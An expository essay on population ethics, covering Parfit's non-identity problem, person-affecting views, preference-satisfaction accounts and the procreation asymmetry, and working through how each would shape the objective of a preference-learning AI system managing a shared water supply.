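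The third step is that if the people who live under the worse policy have lives worth living, having those lives is not worse for them than never existing. Philosophers disagree about whether causing someone to exist can benefit that person, but Parfit points out that the argument doesn't depend on the answer. The worse policy either benefits these people or leaves them no worse off.

A policy that changes who will exist could greatly lower the quality of life for centuries and still be worse for nobody who ever lives. This is a problem for person-affecting views, which build on the natural thought that what is bad must be bad for someone. On an *impersonal view*, an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular. The introductory article *Population Ethics* explains that person-affecting views often include a second principle, that we cannot compare a person's well-being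 in an outcome where they exist with their well-being in one where they don't. Together, the two principles exclude from the comparison anyone who exists under only one policy.

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) distinguishes the claim that an outcome cannot be worse if it is worse for no one from the claim that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one. He rejects both, but one of the replies below rejects only the first.

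### An example: conserve or deplete

Fifty people live in a valley with limited groundwater, and they ask an AI system to manage it. If the system conserves the water, each of them will have a utility of 10, and 100 people who live there later will have 8 each. If it depletes the water, each of the fifty will have 11, but a different 100 people will live there later, with only 5 each. All of these lives are worth living, and for now the numbers are on a common scale.

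| | Conserve | Deplete |
|---|---|---|
| 50 living people | 10 each | 11 each |
| 100 later people | 8 each | 5 each (different people) |
| Total utility | 1,300 | 1,050 |

One way to choose is to compare each person's position under the two plans. If $P_C$ and $P_D$ are the sets of people who ever live under conservation and depletion, only those in both sets have two positions to compare, and the net gain from depletion is

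$$\sum_{i \in P_C \cap P_D} \left[u_i(D) - u_i(C)\right] = 50 \times 1 = 50$$

The system therefore depletes the water. If it instead adds up the utilities of everyone who would exist under each plan, it gets 500 + 800 = 1,300 for conserving and 550 + 500 = 1,050 for depleting, so it conserves.

Suppose instead that the same 100 later people would exist under both plans. Each would lose 3 from depletion, so the person-by-person comparison would give 50 − 300 = −250, which equals the difference between the two totals. Both methods would then choose conservation. The lives under each plan are as good as they were in the original case, and the only change is that the later people are now the same individuals under both plans.

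In intermediate cases, *k* of the later people would exist either way. The comparison then gives 50 − 3*k*, so the system conserves only if *k* is at least 17. In the model above, it would conserve if the losses fell on the fourth generation, where about 21 in 100 people are the same, but not if they fell on the fifth, where only about 4 are. Harm to distant generations would quickly stop counting, even though nobody had given the system a discount factor.

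### Which objectives the problem defeats

The non-identity problem defeats objectives that judge a plan by whether particular people end up better or worse off than they would otherwise have been. Such objectives include adding up each person's gains and losses, and forbidding plans that make anyone worse off. The second permits depletion but forbids conservation, because conservation leaves 50 living people with 10 when they could have had 11. Giving everyone affected a veto over plans that are worse for them does no better, because only those 50 people would have a reason to use it, and they would object to conservation.

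It does not defeat an objective that adds up the utilities of whoever exists. The formula for many-person assistance games would need one change, so that the list of people depends on the plan. If $P(a)$ is the set of people who will ever live under plan $a$, the machine would maximise

$$U(a) = \sum_{i \in P(a)} u_i(a)$$

The machine would not have to predict which individuals will be born, only how many there will be and how well they will live.

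The machine would, however, need to know more about people's utility scales than it does when the same people exist under every plan and their zero points cancel. Here, the zero points of 100 people affect only the first total and those of another 100 affect only the second, so they cancel only if everyone's scale has the same zero. If we raise every number by 2, both totals go up by 300 and conservation still wins by 250. But if we lower the zero by 4 units only for the later people under depletion, their lives come out at 9 instead of 5, the total for depletion rises to 1,450, and depletion wins. So the machine must judge that one person's life is better than another's, not merely that one gains more than the other loses, and it can't learn this from anyone's choices between their own possible futures.

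A machine that counted only the 50 living people, and found that they cared about nobody else, would also deplete the water, by 550 to 500. It would do so because it gives later people no weight, not because of the non-identity problem. It would make the same choice even if the same 100 people were going to live there whatever it did. Adding later people to the objective fixes this, but the non-identity problem then arises if the machine counts them only by comparing each person's position under the different choices.

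If the living do care about later people, the result depends on exactly what they care about. Suppose each of the 50 cares about the well-being of everyone who lives in the valley later, whoever they are, with a caring factor of *c*. Leaving aside their feelings for one another, conservation is worth 500 + 50*c* × 800 to them and depletion is worth 550 + 50*c* × 500, so they prefer conservation if *c* is above 1/300, or about 0.0033. But if they instead want not to harm anybody, a machine that applied Parfit's argument could drain the valley and correctly report that, by their own standard, they had harmed no one.

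Many of them would probably protest that this was not what they meant. Parfit reports that he did not become less concerned about later generations when he first saw the problem, and that the same is true of many others. But a machine that had learned their preferences from everyday behaviour might miss this, because in everyday life an action that leaves people badly off has usually made them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Wanting not to make people worse off and wanting people not to be badly off would lead to the same choices in nearly every case the machine had learned from.

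### Comparing positions instead of people

Parfit's first proposal, Q, applies when the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes. Under Q, an outcome is worse if the people who live in it are worse off than those who would have lived in the other. In the valley, 100 later people at 5 are worse off than 100 others at 8, so depletion is worse in that respect. Whether it is worse overall depends on how the later people's shortfall of 300 compares with the living people's gain of 50, and Q has no rule for weighing the two. The plain sum and the average each provide a rule, and both agree with Q when the numbers of people are equal, but they can rank outcomes differently when the numbers differ.

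To apply Q, an assistant would have to represent how many people there will be and how well off each will be, but not who they are. It could rank the 100 later people under each plan from worst off to best off and compare the plans rank by rank.

Parfit tests whether it should make a difference who the future people are by imagining two medical programmes, with funding for only one. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that would give their child a disability, and treat it. The second would test women before they conceive for a condition that would have the same effect but goes away within two months, and advise those who have it to wait. Either programme would reduce the number of children born with the disability by 1,000 a year, though a life with the disability is still worth living. If the first is cancelled, 1,000 children a year will have a disability that doctors could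 have prevented. If the second is cancelled, 1,000 other children a year will have it, but they would never have existed if the programme had gone ahead, because their mothers would have waited and had different children.

Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile, and calls this the No-Difference View. Some people he knows disagree, but more agree. An assistant that only compared how well off each person would be under each programme would always fund pregnancy testing, even if testing before conception could prevent ten times as many cases.

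By 2017, Parfit had noticed that many people hold a middle position, on which bad effects matter less when they are worse for nobody. On that position, depleting the valley can still be the worse choice. If the later people's shortfall counts for half as much because they are different people, it is still 150, compared with a gain of 50 from depletion. Depletion is better only if the shortfall counts for less than a sixth of an ordinary loss.

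A different reply keeps the idea that depletion is worse for someone, but changes what "someone" refers to. The mayor of a town may be better paid than ten years ago even though no individual ever got a rise, because the new mayor has a higher salary. Similarly, "the people who live in this valley a century from now" can be worse off under depletion, although the phrase picks out different people under each plan. Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, proposes an approach of this kind, using what is good for whoever fits a description. Philosophers call this *de dicto* goodness, and they call what is good for a particular individual *de re* goodness.

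Concern of this kind suits a preference-based assistant because people's preferences about the future often already take this form. The grandmother who wants fish in the sea has no particular great-grandchildren in mind. The assistant would have to represent roles, such as "our first child" or "the residents in 2126", and match them across outcomes. The choice of roles can change which outcome counts as better. Suppose that under depletion, 50 of the later people are descendants of the present villagers and live at 9, while the other 50 are newcomers and live at 1. The average is still 5. If everyone would live at 8 under conservation, depletion is worse for "the valley's residents" but better for "our descendants".

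Parfit had considered a simpler version of the reply in 1984. He compared it to praising a general for always being on the winning side, when the general could do that either by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he was about to lose. Only the first shows military skill. Similarly, we can make things better for "her child" by helping a particular child or by arranging for a different child to be born. Parfit allows that the second may be better, but he argues that the familiar principle against making people worse off doesn't explain why, so we still need a new principle. The lack of one is not a serious obstacle for an assistant that is learning what people want, since people can care about their descendants, whoever they turn out to be, without a theory of why they should. It matters more to a designer who wants to give later people weight of their own.

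A designer could also have the machine treat later people as the same individuals under every plan. According to *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* (2020), Parfit once suggested that in policy debates we should act as if we had never noticed the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes how Tim Mulgan goes further. He thinks the best moral code to teach a society would include two mistakes, that our choices don't affect who will exist and that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for someone, because they cancel each other out. They do in the valley, where the machine gets −250 for depletion and so conserves. But the machine would be working with a model of the world that its designers know to be false, and the pretence doesn't help when one plan leads to more people than another.

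In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) treats identity as a matter of degree. The question would then be how much the people who exist under one plan have in common with those who exist under the other, rather than whether they are the same people. However, he also weights each person's well-being by their connection to whoever is choosing.

### Harms and rights that need no comparison

Other philosophers accept that depletion leaves nobody worse off but maintain that it still harms people. Seana Shiffrin imagines a gold bar that falls from the sky as a gift and hits you on the head. She argues that it has harmed you even if the gold more than makes up for the injury. Elizabeth Harman holds that an act harms people if it causes them to be in a bad state, such as pain, disease or disability, whether or not they would otherwise have been better off. Eduardo Rivera-López makes a related proposal, described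 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that we harm a child by creating it if its life falls below some normal standard, even if that life is worth living.

The implications of Harman's view for the valley depend on what the lives are like, which the numbers in the table don't show. Dust from the dried-out land might cause lung disease, so that a later person's 5 under depletion consists of 9 for the good things in life minus 4 for illness, while a later person's 8 under conservation is 9 minus 1. Depletion would then involve 400 units of bad states and conservation only 100. But if the later people under depletion are no sicker and just have less to enjoy (6 minus 1), the two plans involve the same amount of harm, and this view gives no reason to conserve. On Rivera-López's version, whether a plan harms the later people depends on the standard. If it is 6, only depletion harms them;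 if it is 4, neither plan does; and if it is 9, both do.

An assistant built on these accounts would need a record of what is bad in each life and a standard for what counts as bad. A preference ranking provides neither, because it shows only which whole futures a person would choose over others. The assistant would also have to weigh the good in each life against the bad. Otherwise, it could minimize harm by making sure nobody lived in the valley.

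James Woodward appeals to rights instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells one of his examples, in which an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life, but it still violated his right not to suffer racial discrimination. Perhaps resource depletion likewise violates the rights of people who owe their existence to it.

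It is hard to say which right that would be. If later people have a right to live as well as the present generation, conservation violates it too, since 8 is less than 10. If they have a right to a minimum of 6, only depletion violates it. Parfit doubts that they have a right to a share of any particular resource, because we could use one up without wronging our successors if we also left them technology that gave them the same opportunities. If later people would live much better than we do even after depletion, he thinks no plausible right would entitle them to even more. There would still be some reason not to deplete, because other people could have lived much better than them. Herstein (2012) raises the more basic difficulty that the non-identity argument seems to leave future people with no rights at all on either of the two main theories of what rights are.

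People may also waive their rights. Parfit recalls a British politician who welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, and a middle-aged man who replied with an angry letter to *The Times*. The man's mother had been 14 when he was born. His early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive, and he found it outrageous to suggest that it would have been better if he had never been born. Parfit thinks it would have been better if the mother had waited, but that the man's rights cannot be the reason, because he could waive them. David Velleman disagrees, arguing that being glad to have been born does not waive a person's right to a good enough start.

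A purely preference-based assistant would tend to agree with Parfit here. It would predict that the later people will be glad to exist and could treat that as consent. To protect their rights as Woodward or Velleman understands them, it would need a list of rights that predicted preferences cannot override. That would violate Russell's first principle, which requires that satisfying preferences be the assistant's only objective.

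The most damaging objection to both kinds of account comes from a pair of cases in Parfit's 2017 essay. Any child Sarah conceives will have a disease that has no early effects but will kill the child at 40. Clare's child will have the same disease if she conceives now, but if she waits two months, she will have a different child who will live to 80. Most people would think Sarah may have a child and Clare should wait. But if Clare doesn't wait, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. If Clare acts wrongly and Sarah does not, the reason must be that Clare could have had another child with a longer life, not that she harmed her child or violated that child's rights.

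The same reasoning applies to the valley. In a second valley, the water ran out long ago, so anyone born there later will live at 5 whatever the inhabitants do. Few people would say that the inhabitants wrong their children by having them. Yet those children's lives are just like the lives that follow depletion in the first valley, and an assistant that counted only harms and rights violations among people who actually exist would score both sets of lives the same.

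A defender of rights might answer that the first valley's inhabitants profit from leaving others badly off, while the second valley's do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal of this kind, in which the wrong is exploiting future people. Exploitation would explain the difference between the valleys as long as each living person gains 1 from depletion. But if those people drained the water out of carelessness and gained nothing, they would not be exploiting anyone, even though the later people would be just as badly off.

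### Accepting the conclusion

David Boonin argues that none of these solutions succeeds and that we should accept that choices like depletion are not wrong. As Parfit reads him, Boonin does not deny that such choices make things go much worse. He compares them to failing to give a fairly small sum of money that would save a distant child's life. Most of us think it would be better to give, but that we do nothing wrong if we don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boonin also suggests that our intuitions mislead us because someone has usually made people with poor lives worse off, and we find it hard to keep in mind that no one has done so in these cases.

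An assistant that followed Boonin would have to represent how good each outcome is separately from which acts are permissible. It could rate conservation as better, by 1,300 to 1,050, and still treat both plans as permissible. It would choose conservation if instructed to bring about the best outcome it permissibly could, but depletion if instructed to do what its owners wanted within the limits of what is permissible, and they wanted the extra unit each.

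Boonin admits that some implications of his view are hard to believe. Suppose a wealthy society chooses a risky energy policy to live slightly better, and 500 years later toxic waste leaks and kills tens of thousands of people who would not have existed under a safer policy. On his view, the choice was not wrong. An AI assistant permitted to act on this view could bury waste carelessly as long as the leak came late enough, which seems a good reason not to permit it.

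Parfit replies that the comparison with charity works only because giving requires a sacrifice from us. We can remove the sacrifice from the valley case by supposing that the living have 10 under either plan. Depletion then makes things much worse and benefits nobody alive, yet on Boonin's principle it is still not wrong. Parfit finds it more plausible that an act is wrong if it makes things go much worse and an alternative would be worse for no one and have no other moral flaw. Here, an assistant that only compared people's positions would be indifferent between the plans and might choose at random.

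### Counting people who might have existed

If the reason to conserve is the lives that other people could have had, an objective might need to take account of people who never exist. The philosopher Melinda Roberts tries to do this while keeping a person-affecting view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that the usual argument compares probabilities taken at different times. After depletion, a later person can say that they would almost certainly not have existed otherwise. But just before the choice, their chance of existing was tiny under depletion too, because nobody could predict exactly when their parents would conceive them. If the chance is equally small either way, their prospects are better under the plan that would give them the better life.

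Suppose there are 100 trillion possible people, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of living in the valley later under either plan. If never existing counts as zero, each has an expected utility of 8 trillionths under conservation and 5 trillionths under depletion, so conservation gives every one of them a higher expected utility. Across all 100 trillion, these expected utilities add up to 800 and 500, the same figures for later people as in the plain sum. An assistant can therefore reach the same result from how many people will live and how well, without listing the possible people.

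Some philosophers have criticised this use of probabilities, and it does not cover every case. Clare's first possible child has no chance of living to 80, because that child will have the disease if it exists. Roberts and her co-author David Wasserman reply that the choice is less clearly wrong in such cases.

Parfit came to think that he had made a bad mistake in 1984 by relying on impersonal principles such as Q, since many people believe that this part of morality should be about what is good or bad for people. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, had strongly criticised his case for a more impersonal ethics. In his 2017 essay, Parfit defends the Wide Principle. It holds that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, even if the two outcomes benefit different people. For example, depletion might give 100 later people lives worth 5 each, when conservation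 would have given 100 different people lives worth 8 each. Depletion is worse for none of these people, but it benefits people less. The principle treats a life worth living as a benefit to the person who has it, even though never existing would not have been worse for that person.

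## Whether creating a satisfied preference is a gain

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, think Parfit could have gone further and said that a good life is better for the person who has it than never existing. If so, a machine that tries to make people better off may have a reason to create new people. Otherwise, it could create a thousand people with excellent lives without making anyone better off.

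### Whether existing can be better for someone than never existing

In 1967, the philosopher Jan Narveson asked whose happiness increases when a happy child is born. The child was not less happy before birth, because there was no child then, so Narveson concluded that the question of whether being born made the child happier has no sensible answer.

John Broome later gave a short argument for a similar conclusion. Suppose Nora has a good life. If living is better for her than never having lived, then never having lived would have been worse for her. But then Nora would never have existed, so nothing could have been worse for her. Living therefore cannot be better for her than never having lived. The same reasoning implies that even a life of nothing but torment could not be worse for Nora than never having lived, which makes the argument harder to accept.

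In *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, Bykvist also denies that anyone is better or worse off for having been created. He argues that nothing has value for people who do not exist, not even neutral value, so there is nothing to compare a created person's life with. He allows that we can benefit people by creating them, but only in the sense that we create things that are good for them. Nora's friendships are good for her, but they don't make her better off than if she had never been created.

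Arrhenius and Rabinowicz agree that nothing would have been worse for Nora if she had never existed, but they deny that this prevents her life from being better for her than never existing. "Better for" relates a person and two states of affairs, here Nora, her living and her never living. They assume that a relation holds only if everything it relates exists. The two states are abstract and exist whether or not they come about, but Nora exists only if she lives. Since she does live, her life can be better for her than never existing. If she had never lived, she would not have been there to be related to the two states, so the comparison would not have held. They think Broome wrongly assumes that it still would have. They suggest that we naturally make this assumption because we are used to comparing outcomes in which the person exists either way.

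A critic could ask how Nora's life can be better for her than a state in which she has no level of well-being at all. Melinda Roberts gives people who never exist a well-being of zero. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this nonsensical, since a person has to exist to have any well-being. They propose asking instead what Nora's guardian angel would prefer for her sake. The angel would prefer a good life for Nora to no life, and no life to a life of torment, without having to assign her a level of well-being if she never exists.

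Anyone persuaded by Broome may doubt that the angel has any basis for choosing when Nora never exists in one of the options. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also discuss an objection that they consider serious. It holds that what makes things better for Nora is her actually living, not an abstract state, and that her living and her never living can't stand in any relation to each other because they can't both come about. The reply is that this would rule out far too much. A country can't be at peace and at war at the same time, but nobody concludes that peace can't be better than war.

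Holtug's *On the value of coming into existence* (2001) defends the stronger claim that never coming into existence can itself harm or benefit a person. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's view does not depend on this claim. On their view, a couple who decide against a third child have not made things worse for anyone, even though existence would have been better for the child.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz acknowledge that their view makes the Repugnant Conclusion harder to avoid. Suppose 100 people have a utility of 10 each. A change would raise them to 11 and add 900 people with 1 each, whose lives are just worth living. If existing is better for those 900 than never existing, the change is better for all 1,000 people, and it seems hard to deny that the result is better. Sharing the same total equally would give everyone 2, which anyone who cares about equality should think at least as good. It follows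 that 1,000 people at 2 are better than 100 people at 10, and with larger numbers the same steps lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz say that readers may take this as a reason to accept that conclusion, to distrust one of the steps, or to deny that existing can be better for anyone than never existing.

Denying that existing can be better or worse for someone also creates a problem, at least for anyone with a person-affecting view. Suppose a machine can bring about either a future population with excellent lives or a different population of the same size with hellish ones, and people already alive fare equally well either way. If the denial is correct, neither future is better for anyone, so a person-affecting view gives the machine no reason to avoid the hellish one. Broome and Parfit avoid this result because they do not hold such a view.

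Neither answer therefore settles whether a satisfied preference makes the world better. Broome could say that it does, although it makes nobody better off. To judge a life in which Nora gets most of what she wants, the guardian angel needs to know whether getting it adds something good to her life or only prevents something bad.

### The thing preferred and the fact of satisfaction

Russell uses "preference" to mean a ranking of whole futures, but philosophers in this debate often use it to mean a single want. Preference utilitarians hold that what matters is whether people's preferences are satisfied. In *Value Based on Preferences*, Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) ask what exactly is valuable when a preference is satisfied.

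Suppose a retired sailor wants the old lighthouse to stay standing, and it does. Österberg thinks the value lies in the satisfaction of the sailor's preference, which requires both the

 want and the standing lighthouse. On Rabinowicz's reading, the value lies in the object of the preference, the lighthouse's standing. The sailor's wanting it explains why it is valuable but is not part of what is valuable.

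Now suppose that a machine could create Mina, who would also want the lighthouse to stand, and that the lighthouse will stand whether or not she exists. On the satisfaction reading, creating her produces a second satisfied preference and so perhaps a second thing of value. On the object reading, creating her adds nothing, because the lighthouse stands either way.

Rabinowicz judges every possible outcome by the preferences people actually have, including outcomes in which nobody has those preferences. If Mina exists, her preference raises the value of the lighthouse equally in the outcome with her and in the outcome without her, so it doesn't make the first outcome better than the second. Even if people would otherwise demolish the lighthouse, a machine could get whatever value there is in keeping it without creating Mina. Only the satisfaction reading gives the machine a reason to create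 a preference in order to satisfy it.

The object reading can still support creating people if someone wants them to exist. If the sailor hopes for grandchildren, their existence is the object of his preference. His preference then gives a reason to create them, and the grandchildren's own satisfied preferences do not add to that reason.

Rabinowicz and Österberg link each of the two readings to an imaginary observer. An ideal spectator is benevolent but detached, and wants everyone's wishes to come true. An ideal participant identifies with other people and adopts their preferences. Van Roojen (1996) doubts that the participant is a utilitarian. In his view, someone who adopts other people's preferences seems to treat them as good judges of what is valuable, while a utilitarian cares about how well their lives go.

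The two can differ sharply. Suppose people in fact love the lighthouse, and we ask what would be best if they had grown up caring only about the harbour. On Rabinowicz's version, it would still be best to keep the lighthouse, even if removing it would give everyone the harbour they wanted. Van Roojen suggests fixing this by judging each outcome by the preferences of the people in it and treating the things they want as part of their good. This resolves the harbour case, but it probably also restores the reason to create Mina, since a standing lighthouse would be part of her good and things would go well for one more person.

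Russell's phrase "the realization of human preferences" fits either reading. The two-player assistance game is closer to the object reading, because Harriet's parameter $\theta$ stays fixed while the robot compares outcomes. The robot adopts her preferences and gains nothing by giving her new ones. The extended sum, which counts everyone who would exist under each plan, is closer to the satisfaction reading. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* points out that preferences can be satisfied by changing the facts to fit them or by changing them to fit the facts. A machine that values satisfaction itself could do either, and could also create people who are easy to satisfy.

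### Four ways to score a new person

Even on the satisfaction reading, a satisfied preference need not count as a gain. A machine's objective could reward satisfaction, penalise frustration, or do both. *Preferences* (Fehige and Wessels, 1998) collects several competing answers, including those in essays by Peter Singer, R. M. Hare and Christoph Fehige on actions that determine which preferences will ever exist.

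The simplest answer is that every satisfied preference makes the world better and every frustrated one makes it worse. On this additive view, if all preferences are equally strong, each satisfied preference counts as +1 and each frustrated one as −1.

Singer proposed a different way of counting preferences in the *New York Review of Books* in 1980. He suggested that creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit in a moral ledger, and that satisfying the preference merely cancels the debit. A new preference therefore counts −1 when it arises and +1 if the person gets what they want, so the total is never more than zero.

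Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, reaches nearly the same result without the image of a debt. He argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference and having no preference are equally good, a doctrine he calls antifrustrationism. On this view, a satisfied preference counts as 0 and a frustrated one as −1. He asks us to imagine painting the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and giving Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Kate now has a satisfied preference, but he thinks we have done her no favour.

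A machine could also count only people who already exist, leaving out the preferences of anyone it might create.

Suppose Nora does not yet exist. If she existed, she would have ten equally strong preferences and would satisfy nine of them. The table gives her score under each rule, and her score if she satisfied only one of the ten. It leaves out her effects on everyone else.

| Rule | Nine of ten satisfied | One of ten satisfied |
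|---|---|---|
| Additive view | 9 − 1 = +8 | 1 − 9 = −8 |
| Singer's ledger | −10 + 9 = −1 | −10 + 1 = −9 |
| Antifrustrationism | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 9 = −9 |
| Existing people only | 0 | 0 |

The additive view favours creating Nora if she would satisfy nine preferences, while Singer's ledger and antifrustrationism count even that life as a loss. The rule that counts only existing people is neutral about creating her however many preferences she would satisfy, so it gives no reason to avoid creating someone who would get almost nothing they wanted.

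Singer's ledger and antifrustrationism always agree once a life is over, but they can differ before then. Suppose that at 30 Nora has satisfied four of her ten preferences and still hopes to satisfy the other six. The ledger stands at −6, but an antifrustrationist can say that nothing has gone wrong yet. A machine that planned only as far as her thirtieth birthday would calculate a loss of 6 under the ledger and no loss under antifrustrationism.

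### The additive view and R. M. Hare's possible people

The usual argument for the additive view is that if it is good for people to get what they want, then more of this is better. The view also explains why a long and happy future for humanity might matter. But it can require a great deal of people now alive. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, makes this point about total utilitarianism, the corresponding view about welfare. If the far future would otherwise contain $10^{20}$ happy people, total utilitarianism could require everyone now alive to make enormous sacrifices so that it contains $10^{40}$ instead.

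A supporter could limit what any one generation must give up, as a designer who rejects a discount rate might. This limit would protect the living from ruin, but a machine would still have a reason to use any spare resources to create more satisfied people, even if nobody alive wanted that.

R. M. Hare (not the Hare who wrote about *de dicto* goodness) reached similar conclusions by a different argument. In a 1975 paper on abortion, he extended the Golden Rule to say that we should do to others what we are glad that others did to us. If you are glad that your parents conceived you and did not end the pregnancy, then other things being equal you should do the same for a possible child who would have a life like yours. Hare did not require the child to exist already, so on his view, if Nora would be glad to have lived with nine of her ten preferences satisfied, that counts in favour of creating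 her.

This argument seems to imply that couples do something wrong whenever they could conceive a happy child and don't. Hare accepted that it extends to contraception and even abstinence. But his principle applies only when other things are equal, so harm to the parents, their existing children or everyone else can outweigh the reason to have another child. A deeper problem is that being glad someone did something doesn't imply that they had a duty to do it. You might be very glad that a stranger paid for your education without thinking that strangers must pay for other people's.

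Hare also held that it is worse for a merely possible person to remain merely possible than to have a life. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this claim "seemingly preposterous" and say that it attracted little support when he made it. On their own view, Nora's life can be better for her than never existing, even though she would not lose out if she were never born. But this view gives less support to a duty to create her, because breaking the duty would not be worse for anyone.

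### Parfit's drug and preferences about a whole life

In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a case that tests the additive view within one life. Suppose somebody makes you addicted to a drug, and you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire becomes painful only if it goes unmet for an hour, and you will always have enough of the drug to satisfy it at once. The doses give you no pleasure or pain, and the rest of your life goes on as before.

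After 40 years, you would have satisfied about 14,600 strong desires that you would not otherwise have had. Adding up single desires implies that the addiction has greatly improved your life, which hardly anyone would accept.

Parfit distinguishes theories that add up single desires from theories that count only *global* preferences, which are about your life as a whole or a large part of it. You would probably prefer a life without addiction to a life with one, even if you knew that you would satisfy every craving. If so, a theory based on global preferences counts the addiction as a loss. Parfit also imagines a choice between 50 years of very high quality and an endless life that is barely worth living. Adding up single desires would eventually favour the endless life, but many people would prefer the 50 years.

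Since Russell defines preferences as rankings of whole futures, his machine should handle the drug case correctly. It would go by which of the two lives you prefer, much as in his example of the two films, and would not count cravings.

The AI can't ask Nora the same question before deciding whether to create her. You exist with or without the drug, so your preference between the two lives can settle the matter. Nora has no preference to consult unless someone creates her. She may then be glad to be alive, but that is a new preference, and we still need to know whether satisfying it is a gain. The additive view counts it as a gain, while Singer's ledger and antifrustrationism count it as zero, and this disagreement is the same for one large preference as for ten small ones.

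The drug case also gives less support to global preferences than it seems to, because an antifrustrationist can explain it without them, by saying that creating 14,600 desires and satisfying them all achieves nothing. Anyone who finds this explanation more natural should treat the case as evidence against the additive view, about creating people as well as creating cravings.

### Debts that nobody can fully repay

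Antifrustrationism and Singer's ledger, which can be called debt views, give no reason to fill the world with satisfied people. Their main drawback is that almost every life counts as a loss. If Nora satisfied 999 preferences out of 1,000, she would still score −1, and a world without her would be better, other things being equal. A planet of ten billion such people would score −10 billion, which is worse than the 0 an empty planet would score.

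Debt views also give strange results when they compare populations. One person who satisfied none of their 1,000 preferences would score −1,000, and 2,000 people who each satisfied all but one of theirs would score −2,000. A machine following such a view, if it had to create one of these populations, would create the single miserable person. Making the 2,000 lives longer and fuller would not change the result, because extra satisfied preferences add nothing to the score.

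Russell's notion of preference makes the problem worse, because a ranking has no line above which it counts as satisfied. The natural measure of frustration is how far a person's actual future falls short of their favourite one. If $u_i(a)$ is person *i*'s utility under plan *a* and $u_i^{\max}$ is their utility in the future they rank highest, a debt view gives that person a score of

$$u_i(a) - u_i^{\max}$$

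which is never above zero. Since people's rankings cover much more than their own lives, nobody gets their favourite future. If Nora wants a church on the town square and Mina wants a park there, at least one of them will be in debt whatever the machine does.

The formula has a technical advantage over the additive view because it doesn't depend on where the zero of a person's scale lies. Adding the same constant to both terms leaves their difference unchanged. But the formula needs a best possible future, which may not exist. If Nora would always prefer to live one more good year, her debt has no limit.

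One reply to the empty planet example is that it does not justify emptying ours. People who are alive want to go on living, so killing them would frustrate a huge number of preferences. This is a good reply to killing, but a weaker one to a gradual end through falling birth rates, where protection against extinction would again depend on how much the last generations minded.

Another reply is that our intuitions about the empty planet are unreliable. When we compare it with a nearly perfect world, we may imagine that world's inhabitants losing something, although on the empty planet they never existed. This could partly explain why we favor the nearly perfect world, but many people would still think it better after avoiding this mistake.

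A defender could also count only people's preferences about their lives as a whole and treat such a preference as satisfied if the person is glad to be alive. Nora would then score 0 if she satisfied nine of her ten preferences and was content with the result. The nearly perfect planet would be no worse than the empty one, but no better either. The defender would also need a standard for when a life is good enough, which a ranking does not supply.

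Some philosophers accept the pessimistic conclusion. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, discusses David Benatar, who holds that it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people. Benatar's argument is about pleasure and pain, but it has a similar structure. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it.

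### The procreation asymmetry

Many people would reject both the +8 and the −1. They think we have no duty to have a child merely because the child would be happy, but that it would be wrong to have one who would certainly be miserable. Thomas states this *procreation asymmetry* for choices that don't affect anyone else: we ought not to create people who would certainly have bad lives, and we may, but don't have to, create people who would certainly have good lives.

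Narveson is the best-known defender of the idea. *Population Ethics* quotes his slogan: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." He reasons that utilitarian duties concern how our actions affect people. If we create a miserable child, there is someone whose misery we should have prevented, but if we don't create a happy child, nobody misses out.

Treating the two cases differently is hard to justify. If a child's future misery is a reason not to create it, even though the child does not exist when we decide, then its future happiness seems to be a reason to create it. The rule that counts only existing people ignores both, which is consistent but permits us to create the miserable child.

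Johann Frick offers an explanation in *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020) that compares creating people to making promises. You have no reason to promise your neighbour a lift just so that you can keep the promise, but you do have a reason not to promise a lift you can't give. You must keep a promise if you make one, and you can meet that requirement either by keeping the promise or by never making it. Frick argues that our reasons to care about people's well-being similarly depend on those people existing. We must make sure that people's lives go well if we create them, and we can also meet that requirement by not creating them.

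This explains why happiness and misery differ, and it fits the way many parents think about having children. But if we apply it to each preference separately, it leads back to antifrustrationism. Suppose a machine could create a preference and satisfy it, create it and leave it frustrated, or not create it. By Frick's reasoning, leaving it frustrated is wrong, and the other two options are acceptable. Suppose also that acceptable options are better than wrong ones, and that how two options compare never depends on what else is available. Then having no preference is always better than having a frustrated one, even when satisfying it was never possible, and having a satisfied preference is no better than having none.

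A defender of the asymmetry can apply the conditional duty to whole lives, so that one disappointment doesn't make Nora's existence wrong. Alternatively, the defender can let the comparison depend on the available options. The valley gives some reason for the second response. It may be acceptable to have children who will live at 5 if the only alternative is to have none, but not if the same number of other children could live at 8. A machine that reasoned this way would need its full list of options before it could compare any two, and adding an option could change how it ranked the others.

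A rule that counted bad lives but ignored good ones would also count against creating almost anyone, because nobody can be certain that a child will have a good life. Suppose Nora has a 95 per cent chance of satisfying nine of her ten preferences and a 5 per cent chance of satisfying only one. The additive view gives her an expected score of 7.6 − 0.4 = 7.2, but a rule that ignored good lives would give −0.4.

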